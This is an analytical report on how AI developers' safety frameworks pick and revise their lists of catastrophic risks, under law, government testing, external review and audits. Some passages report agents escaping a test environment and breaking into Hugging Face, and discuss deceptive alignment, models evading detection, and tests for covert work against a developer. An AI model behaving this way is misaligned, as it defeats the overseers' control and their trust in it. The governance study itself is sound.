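| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 in substance |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Any path that meets its five criteria |

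If "thousands" of people means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's own thresholds are 40 times California's for people harmed and 200 times for financial damage. The financial gap matters more, because cyberattacks have already exceeded California's $1 billion threshold. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage. An AI model that did the same damage today without meaningful human oversight could meet California's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's.

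New York's floor fell from 100 people to 50 when the state aligned its law with California's. Lawmakers can have good reasons to align definitions, since companies would rather follow one than two and regulators can compare their reports more easily. But the change shows that a floor can drop without anyone arguing that smaller disasters deserve more attention.

Unlike OpenAI's framework, SB 53 treats harm as catastrophic only if it comes from a single incident. Thousands of separate cases of harm from chatbot dependence could together reach OpenAI's threshold, but they would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53.

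The single-incident rule also excludes slow or accumulating catastrophes, however large, including the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The part of the definition on cyberattacks covers attacks in which the model acts without meaningful human oversight, which leaves out attacks where a person oversees the model while using it as a very skilled assistant. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the AI did most of the work but people stepped in at a handful of decisions, and it is debatable whether that oversight was meaningful.

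### Two documents with two floors

OpenAI responded to these laws with a separate compliance framework and left its *Preparedness Framework* in place. It says the compliance framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the *Preparedness Framework* will continue to define OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks. The compliance framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. This is close to California's threshold, although OpenAI's summary leaves out serious injuries. Anthropic made a similar choice when it moved legal definitions of catastrophe out of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

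The arrangement has so far kept the laws from diluting either company's main list or lowering OpenAI's main floor. For example, OpenAI took persuasion off its list in April 2025, three months before the EU published the final Code with harmful manipulation on it. Because OpenAI has two documents, it could list manipulation for the regulator without changing its own list. With a single document, it would have had to put the risk back among its Tracked Categories or explain to the EU why it was missing.

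The newer document might still draw staff away from the graver risks, because a company can be fined for violating it. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own published framework. The EU can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or up to $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Nobody can fine OpenAI merely for neglecting a voluntary policy. A manager with two overdue assessments and one free tester therefore has a reason to finish the legally required one first.

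The gap between the two documents' minimum levels of harm is less of a problem than it seems, because the documents overlap. For biological weapons, the middle tier of the compliance framework has the same wording as the High threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. For cyberattacks, its top tier matches the Critical threshold. OpenAI lowered its written minimum from thousands of deaths to 50, but it is still looking for the same abilities. One set of tests can therefore meet the requirements of both documents, and testers don't have to search for weaker models that might help cause a death toll just above the new minimum, such as 60.

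The work on manipulation also looks small. OpenAI has defined no tiers for it and calls its approach exploratory. Such an entry takes little of the testers' time, but it also offers people worried about manipulation little beyond naming the risk.

The law has also led to fuller treatment of some grave risks. OpenAI's main list has no general entry for loss of control, and it keeps most of the relevant abilities in its Research Categories, which have no thresholds. In the compliance framework, loss of control is a full category with three tiers. To reach the middle tier, a model must, among other things, be able to reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. Even so, the framework is more specific than the main list about a risk that could be among the worst on any list, although its bar for including risks is lower.

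Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the compliance framework it published for California in December 2025 covers them. Someone who read only the main policy would conclude that Anthropic had left out a danger that OpenAI considers catastrophic.

The second document contains both lesser harms that a strict list would exclude and grave harms that a company's own rules failed to include. Keeping the documents separate prevents the legal threshold from replacing the company's, but it doesn't stop the company from neglecting its own list. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the compliance framework, while the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI merged the two to save effort, the enforceable definition would probably replace the company's own, lowering the threshold to 50 deaths.

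OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to the compliance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. Readers could therefore see a new entry or a lower tier, but not how many people had stopped working on biology to deal with it.

### Government testing and classified knowledge

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before and after release, by agreement with the developers. Their staff can combine AI expertise with advice from security agencies, and neither body profits from a model's sale.

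CAISI and AISI have had their clearest documented effect on safeguards. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the systems the agent had access to and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Both bodies were looking for failures in defences against risks that OpenAI already listed, and OpenAI's list did not change.

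Government tests can also raise a listed risk's priority, as AISI's takeovers of simulated networks did for cyberattacks. But OpenAI credits its decision on Astra's Critical rating mainly to its own tests and expert assessments, and outsiders can't tell how much AISI's work contributed.

The two institutes have their own priorities, which change with governments. AISI was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks and set up a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. These changes moved the institute away from some harms below catastrophic scale and toward others. CAISI got its present name a few months later and was told to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A developer that relied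 on these institutes to choose the risks on its list would get excellent evidence about attacks and much less about slow or political dangers.

Classified advice matters most for nuclear weapons. OpenAI says it will work with national security bodies on how to assess nuclear and radiological risks, because its own staff can't study them fully. Anthropic has gone further by having the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear arsenal, test its models against classified knowledge. In August 2025 the two announced a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones and was 96% accurate in early trials.

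A filter that scores 96% can still flag far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones when the dangerous ones are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects is dangerous, and the filter is right 96% of the time for both kinds. In a million conversations, it would catch 96 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 40,000 harmless ones, and someone would have to sort through them all.

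The partnership nevertheless shows that a government can help with a risk without revealing what it knows, because officials can tell a company which outputs are dangerous and keep the reasons secret. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not for nuclear ones, so the officials' knowledge led to a safeguard but not to an entry on the main list. Readers have to take the omission largely on trust, because the people who could explain it are not allowed to.

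### Scientific reports, industry bodies and METR

Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The report summarises evidence but does not recommend policies or rank risks, so a developer can't simply copy a list from it. Its subjects include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They also include effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves, neither of which is on the lists of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

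OpenAI and Anthropic do not credit the report with any entry on their main lists. It probably influences them indirectly, through individual researchers. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, also led one of the groups that wrote the EU's Code. Markus Anderljung, an author of *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, was a vice-chair of another group. Both could bring what they had learned to a document that developers then had to respond to.

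The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes technical papers on subjects such as testing for biological risk. Since 2025, its members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which can keep each company from having to discover the same danger separately. OpenAI mentions the Forum as a source of feedback on which capabilities could cause severe harm, but doesn't attribute any particular entry on its list to the Forum.

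California's SB 53 may make the Forum matter more. The law requires a developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", as quoted in a later version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The original is a template for companies that have to comply with the EU's Code, and the later version also covers California. If the largest developers agree through the Forum on what to test, a regulator could judge them partly by that agreement. That would be useful if they agreed on demanding tests, but they are poorly placed to agree that a risk created by their own executives belongs on the list.

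METR has supplied more of the structure of these lists than any other outside research group. OpenAI credits it with first proposing responsible scaling policies, the model for most safety frameworks. That credit is for the form of the document, not for any risk in it. METR's template shows how the EU's process might work in practice. The company always assesses the four named risks and adds others based on their link to advanced capabilities, their potential scale, and features such as speed and reversibility.

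In the template, METR also tried to turn legal headings into something a company can test. For the heading on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrote a threshold that covers only chemical and biological attacks that could kill more than 100 people. It left out radiological weapons because they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because attackers can't easily get the material. For manipulation, METR left a placeholder with a note that companies should define a measurable tier. OpenAI's compliance framework resembles the template on both points.

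In the later version of its template, METR says it doesn't believe that the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels, or that it represents what METR would recommend if the law did not require it. A company that copied the template faithfully could therefore come close to meeting its legal duties with a list that METR considers inadequate.

Commissioned research is the hardest route to follow. OpenAI says it may rely on reports it has paid for, but outsiders seldom learn which ones it ordered or what they concluded. The company can also choose what the research covers. If it commissions five studies of biological risk and none of gradual disempowerment, it will have much better evidence for biological risk, which is already on its list.

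Developers have credited outsiders with a few changes to their thresholds. In April 2026 Anthropic rewrote part of its definition of automated AI research after readers pointed out that the old text could mean a doubling in either the speed of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic confirmed that it meant the speed of progress. The difference is large, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the speed of progress. In July Anthropic changed the definition again because of issues that had "come up in discussion", without naming anyone. METR's review, which criticised the company's reasoning on the same subject in May, may have contributed.

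These changes affected when a listed risk triggers stronger safeguards. Laws have so far had more effect on which risks are listed at all than advice has. OpenAI lists manipulation and loss of control as full categories in the document it wrote for regulators, after researchers had warned about both for years.

### External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has the most detailed published rules for letting outsiders examine its reasoning. Version 3.4 of its policy requires at least one external reviewer when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the published version is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each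 decide that the redactions are heavy enough to meet this standard.

Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, but it did not base the declaration on any current model. Under the first condition, the duty may not apply if no single model is "highly capable", even though the company has announced the event that was meant to trigger it. This gap is less serious because the trust has been able to request a review in any case since April 2026.

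Reviewers need experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities and a reason to be candid. Anthropic rules out organisations with a financial interest in the company. The people who carry out the review, and their superiors, may not have such an interest or a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic. The company also says it should not use teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continuing to work with it and similar firms. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve the choice.

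These rules deal well with money and friendship but don't cover intellectual closeness. METR has done most of the published reviewing and also helped Anthropic write the first version of its policy. Its reviewers have repeatedly criticised Anthropic's arguments, so there is little sign that this has made them timid. But people who helped invent a way of sorting risks may be less likely to notice what it leaves out. A specialist in coups or in the history of institutions might ask different questions.

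*Access.* Together, the reviewers see the whole report, except for redactions that Anthropic needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They receive it within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company expects to spend some time answering their questions.

By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report and any release plans that depend on it, so the review can influence the next decision more easily than the current one. Anthropic says it will try to move reviews earlier. METR's review of the August 2026 report appeared in November, when the next report could already have been due.

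Reviewers of Anthropic's reports must address whether the report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks", how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with its main claims, and what would reduce the risks further. They also judge whether the redactions are justified. These requirements don't include asking whether Anthropic has identified the right risks. Reviewers can still do so, because Anthropic doesn't restrict what they publish, apart from confidential information. Anthropic must also explain in each report how it chose its risks, which gives reviewers something to criticise.

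The published reviews have been most useful on the details of listed risks. METR has disagreed with Anthropic less about the overall level of risk than about weak supporting arguments, a gap in the risk model for automated research, and whether the July models had already crossed the threshold. These criticisms are a check on complacency, and some of them required access to the unredacted reports. The reviews have not yet tested whether gradual disempowerment or AI-enabled coups should have their own entries.

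Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. The review covers procedures, not results, so reviewers could confirm that the company published every report on time and still miss a badly chosen list of risks.

The EU's Code (Samwald et al.) requires companies to have qualified external evaluators test each model for the systemic risks the company has identified. A company is exempt if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and can't find anyone suitable. A public call lasting 20 business days counts as a sufficient search. External evaluators can find that a model is better at hacking than its developer believed, but because they start from the developer's list, they have no formal role in adding risks to it.

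### Advice that a company may ignore

The section on outside experts in OpenAI's compliance framework begins with the words "We may solicit and obtain input". Elsewhere, the company says that it takes in feedback from academics, specialists and governments "where appropriate". Both phrases describe something OpenAI does in practice, but they would still be true if it consulted nobody for a year.

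The EU's Code requires a company to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from governments and other outsiders affects its decisions to develop or release a model, but the company may truthfully answer that it has no such process. The rules on finding risks are firmer because staff must consider relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel, though they can still reject a warning.

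There are sensible reasons for leaving companies some freedom. Outside advice is often contradictory, so someone has to choose which to follow. Some of it comes from competitors or people who want to sell a service. A strict duty to consult could also slow a company down when it needs to act within days, as OpenAI did with Astra.

California's law gives companies another reason to write "may". A developer can be liable for failing to follow its own framework, so if it promised to consult experts on every new risk, it could be fined for missing one. A cautious lawyer would recommend "may" regardless of how much the company consults, so the wording is weak evidence of how much OpenAI listens to outside experts. Making frameworks enforceable may also have encouraged vaguer promises.

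A company could keep the right to reject advice but publish the risks that governments, reviewers and researchers had asked it to add, with a sentence or two on why it declined any it left out. OpenAI already promises to give reasons for material changes to its compliance framework, but deciding not to add a risk doesn't change the framework, so OpenAI doesn't have to explain that decision.

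## What changed between versions, and what outside audits found

Outsiders seldom hear when a company turns down a suggested risk, but they can compare each new version of its framework with the last. OpenAI has published two versions and Google four. Anthropic published eight between September 2023 and May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. Meta published its first in February 2025, a week before the French summit, which was the deadline the Seoul signatories had accepted.

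The table lists the main changes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made to entries and thresholds. The reasons for them come from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the framework itself, Anthropic's version log, and Google's frameworks and announcements.

| Version | Subject | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion | Removed | Does not fit the definition of severe harm |
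| OpenAI, April 2025 | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Moved to Research Categories | Classified knowledge and physical barriers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Model autonomy | Split: self-improvement stayed on the main list, the rest moved to Research Categories | The rest did not yet meet the criteria |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Weapons help for moderately resourced states | Added | To clarify which abilities need more than the existing safeguards |
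| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Automated AI research | Split into entry-level research work and a dramatic speed-up | The same |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Automated AI research | Raised: the entry-level threshold went | Part of a full rewrite; no separate reason in the log |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Redefined | To follow the risk model more closely |
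| Google 2.0, February 2025 | Autonomy and deceptive alignment | Autonomy removed as a separate entry, deceptive alignment added | To prepare for systems that deliberately undermine human control |
| Google 3.0, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Added | Google's research on how AI manipulates people |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | Lesser weapons attacks; stealth | Added in a lower tier | To cover risks that appear at lower levels of ability |

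Several of these changes don't appear in the headings. Anthropic has had a threshold for automated AI research since 2024, but its definition has changed, and a model that can do an entry-level researcher's work is much less capable than one that can replace the whole research staff.

The timing of that change looks bad. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the entry-level threshold, and two weeks later it published a policy without that threshold. If a model had crossed it, one of Anthropic's main duties would have been to write a case about the dangers of misaligned models. In Anthropic's defence, although it raised the threshold, it now has to address misalignment in every Risk Report, whatever its models can do.

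### How persuasion left one list and joined another

In 2023 OpenAI graded its models low, medium, high or critical on each of the four dangers it listed. A model reached high for persuasion if it could match a "country-wide change agent", meaning someone who can shift opinion across a nation. It reached critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

The persuasion category affected what OpenAI released. The company rated GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, medium for persuasion and low for the other three dangers. In February 2025 it withheld the model behind its deep research tool from outside developers while it worked out how to assess persuasion. Two months later it took persuasion off the list, which Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported in its headline.

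OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies had to come from society. Mowshowitz accepted the second point for weaker models. But he thought no society could prepare for a model at the old Critical level, and that the purpose of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems. He also gave OpenAI's argument to o3, one of the company's own models. The response described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion as at least a Research Category.

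The chatbot's recommendation proves little by itself, but it points to the weakest part of OpenAI's decision. In the same revision, OpenAI created a middle tier for grave risks that fail one of its criteria, and put nuclear weapons there. It could have put persuasion there too and kept working on risk models and tests. Leaving persuasion out of both tiers implies that OpenAI considered the danger not only hard to measure but also not grave enough.

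Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in version 3.0, in September 2025. The entry covers models whose manipulative abilities someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The law may have contributed, since Google had agreed two months earlier to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which names harmful manipulation. But Google chose to put the entry in its main framework when it could have confined it to a legal document.

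In May 2026 OpenAI listed harmful manipulation again in a legal compliance framework (OpenAI, 2026), but left its main list unchanged. The two documents are consistent because they set different minimum levels of severity, but they show how much a risk's inclusion can depend on who requires it.

The two companies seem to agree that manipulation usually works slowly and that society can respond, but OpenAI's criteria don't specify how capable a model staff should imagine. A model that shifts opinions by a few points, with most of the effect gone within a year, fails the test of being instantaneous or irremediable, but a model at the old Critical level might talk a laboratory worker into releasing a pathogen in one afternoon, which could pass. In cybersecurity, one plausible scenario above the severity floor makes the whole area count as severe. If OpenAI applied that rule to persuasion, the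 dispute would be about whether near-universal persuasion is plausible. OpenAI considered it worth a threshold in 2023, and its stated reasons for the removal do not settle whether it is plausible.

Two careful teams could apply the same five criteria to persuasion and reach opposite conclusions. The criteria still help by showing where the teams disagree, but people have to make the decision.

### Which way the lists have moved

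There is little sign of dilution. OpenAI's main list went from four entries to three, none of them new. Anthropic's earlier thresholds covered chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and its current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Google has added the most, and its lower tier for less severe weapons attacks is the clearest case of a lesser harm joining a list. Google's manipulation entry counts as dilution only if OpenAI is right that manipulation is not a catastrophe.

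Examples of companies *lowering* the severity floor are also hard to find in their main frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm "many individuals". In 2025 the company kept the financial figure and changed "many" to "thousands", which made the floor clearer and probably higher. The floor of 50 deaths appears only in OpenAI's separate legal document.

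OpenAI changed its conditions for release, which some critics saw as a retreat. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release a model that presented more than a medium risk, but can now release a model rated High if it has sufficient safeguards. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 rules judged risk after safeguards were added, so a very capable model could already qualify if they brought its score down to medium. In 2025 OpenAI began assessing a model's ability separately from the adequacy of its protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on an online forum, calls the new structure more sensible.

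There is better evidence of the opposite failure, where a company leaves out a grave risk. In their first frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treated a model's ability to act and sustain itself independently as a danger that could require stronger safeguards. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three lowered its status. Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint that leads to more testing in October, Google removed autonomy as a separate entry in February, and OpenAI moved self-replication and long-range autonomy to its Research Categories in April.

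The companies argued that a model that copies itself onto a rented server has not yet hurt anyone, and that automated AI research may be a better sign that people are about to lose control. Google added deceptive alignment, where a model hides its aims from its overseers, in the same version that dropped autonomy. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that they were trying to survive or multiply, so the breach doesn't prove that the old entry was right. It was still the kind of failure that OpenAI had moved to a tier without thresholds fifteen months earlier.

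Meta has moved toward covering a more serious risk, loss of control. Critics faulted its 2025 framework for omitting that risk. When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it reported tests for loss of control under a new framework.

None of these documents can show *displacement*, because no developer publishes how many people or how much computing power it assigns to each risk. The most specific staffing figures so far come from Anthropic, which late in 2026 postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. This is a large shift toward safety work, but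 the figures aren't divided by risk, so they don't show whether the biology team, for example, grew or shrank.

### The rewrite that OpenAI has not published

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds, and that the framework mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

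OpenAI was fairly specific about safeguards but vague about its list of risks. It promised to "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment, and to involve outside organisations. It gave no date and did not mention adding or removing a risk, though misalignment would be an obvious candidate for the main list after the summer's events.

The new version had not appeared by mid-November. On 1 September OpenAI applied the existing framework to Astra and linked to the April 2025 text. OpenAI's safety news page listed no new framework between 7 October and 9 November. On 18 November OpenAI described several new practices but did not announce a new version. The practices included written safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

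OpenAI's practice is therefore now stricter than its published rules. That is better than being laxer, but it makes the company harder to hold to account, because critics can't check OpenAI against a rule it has not published, and the company can drop an unwritten practice without changing the text. For this reason, one phrase in the November post is worth watching. OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, the panel that advises on whether safeguards are sufficient under the 2025 framework. The wording may mean nothing, since a blog post is not a rule, and only the new text can show whether it matters.

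### Why companies revise their frameworks

Companies prefer to explain changes between versions by citing new evidence, and sometimes that explanation fits. OpenAI began its rewrite within weeks of the Hugging Face breach and of early test results that suggested Astra could be at the Critical level. Google linked its manipulation entry to its own research.

Legal duties best explain why OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their second documents, but explain much less about the main lists. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list while European officials were finishing a code that would require companies to assess manipulation, which a company shaping its list to suit regulators would not do.

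Competition has influenced what companies promise to do about listed risks more than which risks they list. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If so, a six-week delay uses up much of a company's lead, and a promise to stop altogether could eliminate it.

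Some commitments were also hard to keep. When Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, it reviewed its first year and disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that the delay had produced better tests and that a short interval led to rushed ones.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard that its next models would need to meet. The standard had previously excluded only attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded attacks by any sophisticated insider and by any insider compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

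As with the research threshold that Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, the company loosened or replaced a rule around the time it began to matter. A sympathetic reader would say that nobody can find the faults in a rule before using it, while a suspicious reader would say that a promise means little if the company revises it when it becomes hard to keep.

When Anthropic removed the entry-level research threshold, it accepted regular reporting on misalignment, so that change was at least partly a trade. The longer testing interval came with a better system for tracking compliance. The version log shows no comparable gain for the insider exclusion, so of the three changes, it looks most like the company fitting a rule to what it could already do.

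Practical difficulty and competition explain more of the changes to safeguards than new evidence does. They explain less about changes to which risks are listed. A company can easily list a catastrophe if doing so requires nothing expensive, so the pressure to revise tends to fall on the duties attached to the list.

### The dispute over Anthropic's version 3

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's earlier commitment to stop if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It puts some of the most demanding measures in the second group, saying it cannot promise them alone.

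*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin listed this alongside Anthropic's spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and asked what kind of company Anthropic really is.

Amodei replied publicly with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, its strict filtering of biological questions, its delay of the Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but thinks circumstances partly forced several of them. He also thinks a company can be the best of those available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

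Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about version 3, because a company can make many costly choices and still decline to bind itself. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this is right, even if the policy doesn't require it. Later that year it used that freedom to postpone its next model. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

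The postponement shows that Anthropic can slow down without a rule requiring it. But a voluntary delay depends on the judgement of the people in charge at the time, and outsiders can't predict it or object if it doesn't happen. The old pledge was a firmer written commitment, though nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it with a competitor a few weeks behind.

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomed the openness of the Risk Reports that came with version 3, although they rely on self-reporting. Replacing promises to stop at a threshold with regular reports has advantages for a catastrophic-risk list. Such promises don't cover risks that have no threshold, and staff have to explain in each report how they chose the risks it covers. But a report can clearly describe an unacceptable risk without obliging anyone to act.

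### Scores from outside auditors

Most auditors compare what companies have written with a checklist. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), who gave Meta 25% for its coverage of known risks, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect weak practice across the industry.

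The most serious gap in risk identification was that companies generally had no systematic way to look for unknown risks. A developer without one can apply all its other rules carefully and still miss a catastrophic risk. Nearly all the companies also lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

SaferAI, where Stelling and several of her co-authors work, had published ratings using a closely related method in July 2025, so the two assessments are not independent. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules on AI, is broader. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators, which also cover present harms, openness and corporate governance.

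| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |

Both methods rank Anthropic and OpenAI above Google DeepMind and Meta, but they order the last two differently. Meta scored slightly better than Google DeepMind on its written risk management and clearly worse on the index. These results may both be right, because a company can have a tidier policy and a weaker record elsewhere. The marks for risk identification are a better guide to whether a company chose the right catastrophes than either overall score, since the overall scores also cover much else. The index's section on existential safety is also relevant, and no company scored above a D in it.

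Auditors have judged at least one revision a step backward. In late 2024 SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after version 2.0 of its framework replaced some precise thresholds and safeguards with more general descriptions. METR's *Common Elements* sets passages from the companies' frameworks side by side without scoring them, which is more useful for finding what a company omitted than for deciding how much the omission matters.

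In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices*, Sam Coggins and colleagues (2025) classified what OpenAI's framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows, then compared its coverage with a large public catalogue of AI risks. They found that the framework asks for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks and allows the chief executive to release even very dangerous models.

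The finding about coverage is weaker because the catalogue includes discrimination, misinformation and many other harms that OpenAI deliberately handles elsewhere, so a short list of catastrophes was bound to cover little of it. The finding about discretion is harder to rebut, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reached a similar conclusion from an ordinary reading of the framework. It objects that OpenAI doesn't state in the sections on safeguards how sure it must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

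In August 2026, OpenAI acted more strictly than its critics' reading of the text might suggest, pausing a good deal of work on Astra before it had confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. That doesn't refute Coggins and colleagues, whose claim is about what the text guarantees. On their reading, the chief executive is free to decide whether to release a dangerous model or hold it back.

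Audit checklists can cause a company's list to drift toward minor concerns. If an auditor awards marks for each risk a company names, the company can improve its score by adding headings, whether or not anyone tests for those risks. Stelling and colleagues' list consists mainly of severe dangers, so copying it would broaden a company's list without adding many minor risks. Trying to satisfy the catalogue Coggins and colleagues used, however, would fill the list with lesser harms. Auditors could avoid this by giving more credit for a good reason to exclude a risk than for merely naming it.

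### What an auditor cannot see in a document

An auditor who reads only published documents can't tell whether staff follow them. The Hugging Face breach is the clearest example. OpenAI monitored its agents before July 2026, but it later explained that it had concentrated on models in use inside the company and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools. No auditor could have learned this from the April 2025 framework, however many criteria they applied.

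Anthropic's review of its first year contains less dramatic examples. Some tests omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try a problem several times and keeping the best answer. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to give warning well before a larger model became dangerous. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for disclosing them, but outsiders know about them only because the company looked for them and chose to publish what it found.

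Assessors who work inside a company can check more. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their assessors can use unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible, depending on the assessment.

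Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. Its team will examine four claims:

- training did not reward such behaviour;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

An auditor with only a published framework could not check any of these.

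The arrangement still has limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

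The first assessments also concentrate on alignment and safeguards. None of the published aims includes checking whether OpenAI has listed the right catastrophes or how it divides its staff among them. An assessor with access to project records could probably measure displacement within a few weeks, if asked.

### Whether the reviews happen on time

A list can also go out of date because nobody reviews it. Several rules are now meant to prevent this. California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and companies that sign the EU's Code have a similar duty. Google has committed to an annual update. In March 2025, Anthropic also promised to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. That rule is useful because AI models can change a great deal between scheduled reviews.

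Google has revised its framework most regularly, with gaps of about nine, seven and seven months. Anthropic took thirteen months to produce its second version, then published six more by May 2026 and version 3.4 in July. Some of these made only small changes. OpenAI took sixteen months to replace its first version, and nineteen months later it had not published a third. A review doesn't have to lead to a new text, so the gap alone doesn't prove that OpenAI missed a deadline. But OpenAI concluded in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing framework.

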